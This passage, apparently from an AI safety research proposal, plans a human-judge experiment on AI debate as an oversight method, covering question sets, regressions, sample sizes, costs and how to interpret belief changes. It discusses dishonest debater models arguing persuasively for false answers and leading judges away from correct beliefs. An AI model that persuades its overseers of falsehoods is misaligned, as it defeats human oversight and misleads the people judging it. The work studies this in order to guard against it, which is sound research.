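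The three sets would test whether correction and reversal rates stay the same when starting accuracy changes, which is the assumption behind any break-even point. The set with the lowest starting accuracy matters most for oversight, because most judges share a mistake on those questions and a majority vote therefore lowers accuracy. AISI lists several sources of shared errors, including cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

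Each set should also vary in difficulty and in the strength of people's opinions. Among judges who began wrong in the COVID-19 debates, those with a confidence rating below 40 ended up right 62% of the time, compared with 33% for those with a rating above 70. Carro and colleagues also found that gains were about four percentage points larger among less confident judges, but chance could easily explain that difference.

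Judges need something to check the arguments against. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to rest on verifiable evidence, because otherwise a dishonest debater can invent a story in which its answer is true. The questions should therefore concern real subjects on which people have opinions. The debaters should quote from documents that the judge can't see, and software should confirm each quotation. Experts should check the answers beforehand.

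The debaters also have to be able to argue competently for a false answer. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a planned study in which people who couldn't program would judge debates about code. The researchers dropped it, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo (2023) and Claude 3 Opus (2024) couldn't argue well for wrong answers to easy questions. Two small pilots, one with only five judges, were enough to reveal the problem. Much stronger models exist now, but a pilot should still check that a consultant arguing for the false answer persuades a fair number of people. Otherwise, high accuracy would show only that the consultant argued badly.

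Each question would have two debates, one by an ordinary model and one by a model trained to win verdicts. The trained model is included because judges would face a model like it if debate became part of training.

### An analysis chosen in advance

The main results would be the two-by-two table for each arm and the average change in credence in the true answer. The researchers would publish the raw tables and also versions that use the error rate from the retest to correct for classification error.

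The regression needs separate terms for judges and questions. For judges who began right:

log-odds of a harmful reversal = *a*<sub>arm</sub> + *u*<sub>judge</sub> + *w*<sub>question</sub>

Here *a* is the effect of the arm, *u* is how easily this judge gives up right answers, and *w* is how easily people give up the right answer to this question. A second model of the same form would cover corrections among judges who started with the wrong answer. The regressions in the COVID-19 experiment had a term for each judge but none for each claim, so their margins of error don't account for the possibility that debate works on some claims but not others.

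That omission can matter more than the number of judges. Suppose debate's benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With ten questions, the average benefit has a standard error of at least 15/√10, or 4.7 points, however many judges there are. With 60 questions, that minimum falls to 1.9 points. To account for this variation, the model must also let the effect of debate differ between questions.

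The same plan should include rules for missing data. Everyone who gives a first credence counts as a participant, and attention checks come before the first round. The researchers report worst-case bounds that account for everyone who leaves. A ten-point gain stays above zero under those bounds only if fewer than about 9% of judges are missing, so it would be worth paying judges most of their fee on completion.

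### How many judges

For comparing two arms, a standard approximation is:

judges per arm = 7.85 × (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>) ÷ *d*²

The difference to be detected is *d*, and *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the variances of one judge's result in each arm. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. When the result is a change of answer, a correction counts as +1, a harmful reversal as −1 and no change as 0. The variance is then:

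*v* = share corrected + share reversed − (share corrected − share reversed)²

The more judges change their minds, the larger *v* becomes. The steady and volatile protocols both had a net change of ten points, but the variance is 0.13 for the steady one (12% corrected, 2% reversed) and 0.69 for the volatile one (40% corrected, 30% reversed). With no comparison arm, the formula contains only one variance and gives about 100 judges for the steady protocol and 540 for the volatile one, so the expected net change alone is not enough to choose a sample size.

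The next table uses rates close to those for all 324 debate judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where about 18% made corrections and 8% made harmful reversals. It assumes that half of the judges start with the right answer and that errors make 5% of retest judges appear to move in each direction.

| Comparison | Assumed results | Judges per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy, debate and retest | 60% and 50% | 385 |
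| Net change, debate and retest | +10 points and 0 | 275 |
| Reversal rate, debate and retest | 16% and 10% | 980 |
| Reversal rate, debate and consultancy | 16% and 44% | 80 |

Using judges' first answers reduces the number of judges needed to compare accuracy here, because it removes differences that existed before the debate. With a volatile protocol, it would increase that number, because comparing the protocol's net change with the retest would take about 620 judges, more than the 385 needed to compare final verdicts alone. Researchers can avoid choosing between the two methods by using a regression that predicts the final answer from the first, which is at least as precise as either method in a large sample.

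Comparing debate with the retest takes far more judges for reversal rates than for accuracy. Only half of the judges can make a harmful reversal, and errors alone produce a rate of 10%, which leaves a gap of only six points to detect. The difference between debate and consultancy is easy to detect because consultancy is much worse.

Carro and colleagues chose their planned sample size for a different purpose, which was to detect a medium-sized difference in how the protocols affected the two belief groups. They calculated that they needed 200 judges, or 20 for each combination of protocol and general belief. In a group of 20 debate judges with the true belief, about 13 would start out right, and one or two of those would reverse. The study ended up with 507 judges, but the main debate group still had only four harmful reversals.

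To support debate, the experiment has to show that reversals are rare, which is harder than showing that two rates differ. A reasonable standard is that debate's reversal rate is at most five percentage points above the retest's. If both rates are really 10%, the experiment needs about 565 initially right answers per arm to establish this.

Each judge answers four questions and will start out right on about two. If a tenth of the variation in reversals comes from lasting differences between judges, those two answers are worth slightly less than two independent ones, so the number of initially correct answers needed per arm rises from 565 to about 620. This requires roughly 310 judges per arm, or 320 to be safe, and 1,600 across the five arms. With that many judges, the retest would estimate a 5% error rate to between about 4% and 6%, and the end-only arm would allow the effect of being questioned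 on final accuracy to be estimated to within about four points.

Credences are a useful supplement because they capture changes too small to alter a judge's answer. If individual changes in credence have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a difference of 0.05 in the average change would require about 565 independent sessions per arm, which is fewer than the design has.

### Asking again later

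The best precedent for a delayed follow-up comes from outside debate research. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of late 2023. For some, the model argued against the theory by answering the evidence they had given, while for the control group it discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by 20% on average among those who heard the counterarguments, and the effect had not shrunk two months later.

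This makes it plausible that a debate could produce lasting corrections, but doesn't show that one would. The model in that experiment resembled a consultant who always argues for the truth, with no opponent to defend the theory. Everyone selected began by believing the theory, so the experiment couldn't measure how long people keep a false belief that a model has persuaded them to adopt.

Whether a judge's change of mind lasts matters when the same people judge related questions for months, because a false belief from one session can lead to wrong verdicts in later ones. It also matters when someone has to act on the answer after the debate, such as an official deciding whether to approve a system. It hardly matters for much of oversight, such as labeling training data, where the developer records the verdict and the judge can forget the reason a month later without affecting the result.

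A follow-up can also help interpret the changes recorded on the day. If most corrections disappear within two weeks while the retest group's answers stay the same, judges may have been going along with the last argument they read. But forgetting the arguments would produce much the same pattern. Asking judges what they remember of the arguments would help a little in distinguishing the two explanations.

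The follow-up creates an ethical problem that Costello and colleagues largely avoided by having the model argue against conspiracy theories. Debate experimenters normally want to tell judges the correct answer, as Michael and colleagues did after every session, but doing so before the follow-up would ruin it. Waiting leaves some people with a false belief that the experiment gave them. A false belief about a vaccine might do harm within two weeks, unlike one about exoplanets, so the follow-up should leave out questions about health and similar subjects. Everyone should get the answers when it ends.

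### What it would cost

The 1,600 judges would complete 6,400 sessions, which would take about 1,170 hours at 11 minutes each, the average in the COVID-19 experiment. This design would require a large experiment, but Khan and colleagues also used more than a thousand hours of their judges' time.

The COVID-19 researchers paid about $16 an hour for their screening survey, and the recruitment website's fee added a third. At those rates, the main sessions would cost about $25,000, and a five-minute follow-up with everyone would add about $3,000. Running the models, training the debaters and having experts check the questions would cost extra.

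A group with less money should keep the debate and retest arms and drop the other three. The sessions would then cost about $10,000. This design could show whether debate moves judges towards the truth, but not whether consultancy or an article would have done as well. Keeping consultancy instead of the retest, as all four experiments in effect did, would save the same amount but make the reversals impossible to interpret.

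AI judges would be much cheaper, but they have differed too much from human judges to replace them here. They could still help find badly written questions before anyone pays a human to read them.

### Judges who know they will be asked again

One objection to asking so often is that these judges would report a credence six times per question, while real overseers might read a debate and give one verdict. Judges who expect to be asked after every round may read more carefully, or may feel obliged to move the slider a little each time.

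The end-only arm answers part of the objection by measuring whether the questioning changes the final result. If the result is the same, the belief paths still come from people under observation, but they end where they would have without the questioning. If the result differs, the end-only figures are the better guide to ordinary use, and the paths describe a different protocol in which judges keep track of their own opinions. A developer might still prefer that protocol if it made verdicts more accurate.

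Another solution is to ask each judge for a credence before the debate, after one randomly chosen round and at the end. Different judges would report after different rounds, so the experimenters could still calculate the average credence after every round. But they wouldn't have a complete path for any judge, so they couldn't run the movement test or count judges who left the right answer and came back.

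*Can we trust the judge?*, a research proposal, would treat each subclaim within a debate as a trial of its own. It would measure how well a judge tells true subclaims from false ones, and whether the judge is more confident when right. That would help locate where a debate goes wrong and produce many more observations per judge. But it would turn reading a debate into a series of tests, so I would use it on a separate group of judges, to explain failures found in the main experiment.

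The choice of judges may be a bigger departure from real use than the number of questions. The judges here are paid volunteers who judge four debates each, while real overseers would be trained and would judge hundreds. In New York, where judges practised for months and discussed their mistakes, the two best judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them. Spare money would be better spent on repeating the debate and retest arms with experienced judges than on adding volunteers.

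### Results for and against convergence

The evidence for convergence would be strongest if average credence in the true answer rose by at least 0.05 more after debate than after either the retest or the neutral text. Judges who began with the right answer would also have to keep it as often as in the retest, within the five-point margin. The rise would have to appear in all three sets of questions, including the one where most judges began wrong, and in debates by the model trained to win.

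The requirement about the three sets guards against mistaking a loss of confidence for convergence. If hearing both sides only makes judges less sure, those who gave the true answer a credence of 0.8 might fall to 0.6, while those who gave it 0.2 might rise to 0.4.

| Judges who begin right | Average credence before | Average credence after |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
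| 75% | 0.65 | 0.55 |

On the first set of questions, the debate seems to move judges closer to the truth, but the third set shows that it is moving them closer to 0.5. Researchers who used only hard questions, or recruited only people with false beliefs, would report this movement toward 0.5 as a success.

If accuracy rose but the reversal rate was well above the retest's, that would be evidence against convergence, even if corrections outnumbered reversals. Debate would be helping this group on balance while leading many of its members away from the truth, and it could harm a group that started out better informed. If the neutral text worked as well as debate, judges would be approaching the truth, but not because of the debaters.

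The belief paths could also be evidence against debate. If average credence in the truth rose in the first two rounds and then fell as the dishonest debater found better replies, a three-round experiment would look encouraging only because it ended too soon to show the full decline. A path that rose early and then stayed level would be less worrying, because judges would have learned what they could from the debate. Fixing their remaining errors would probably require better evidence or better judges.
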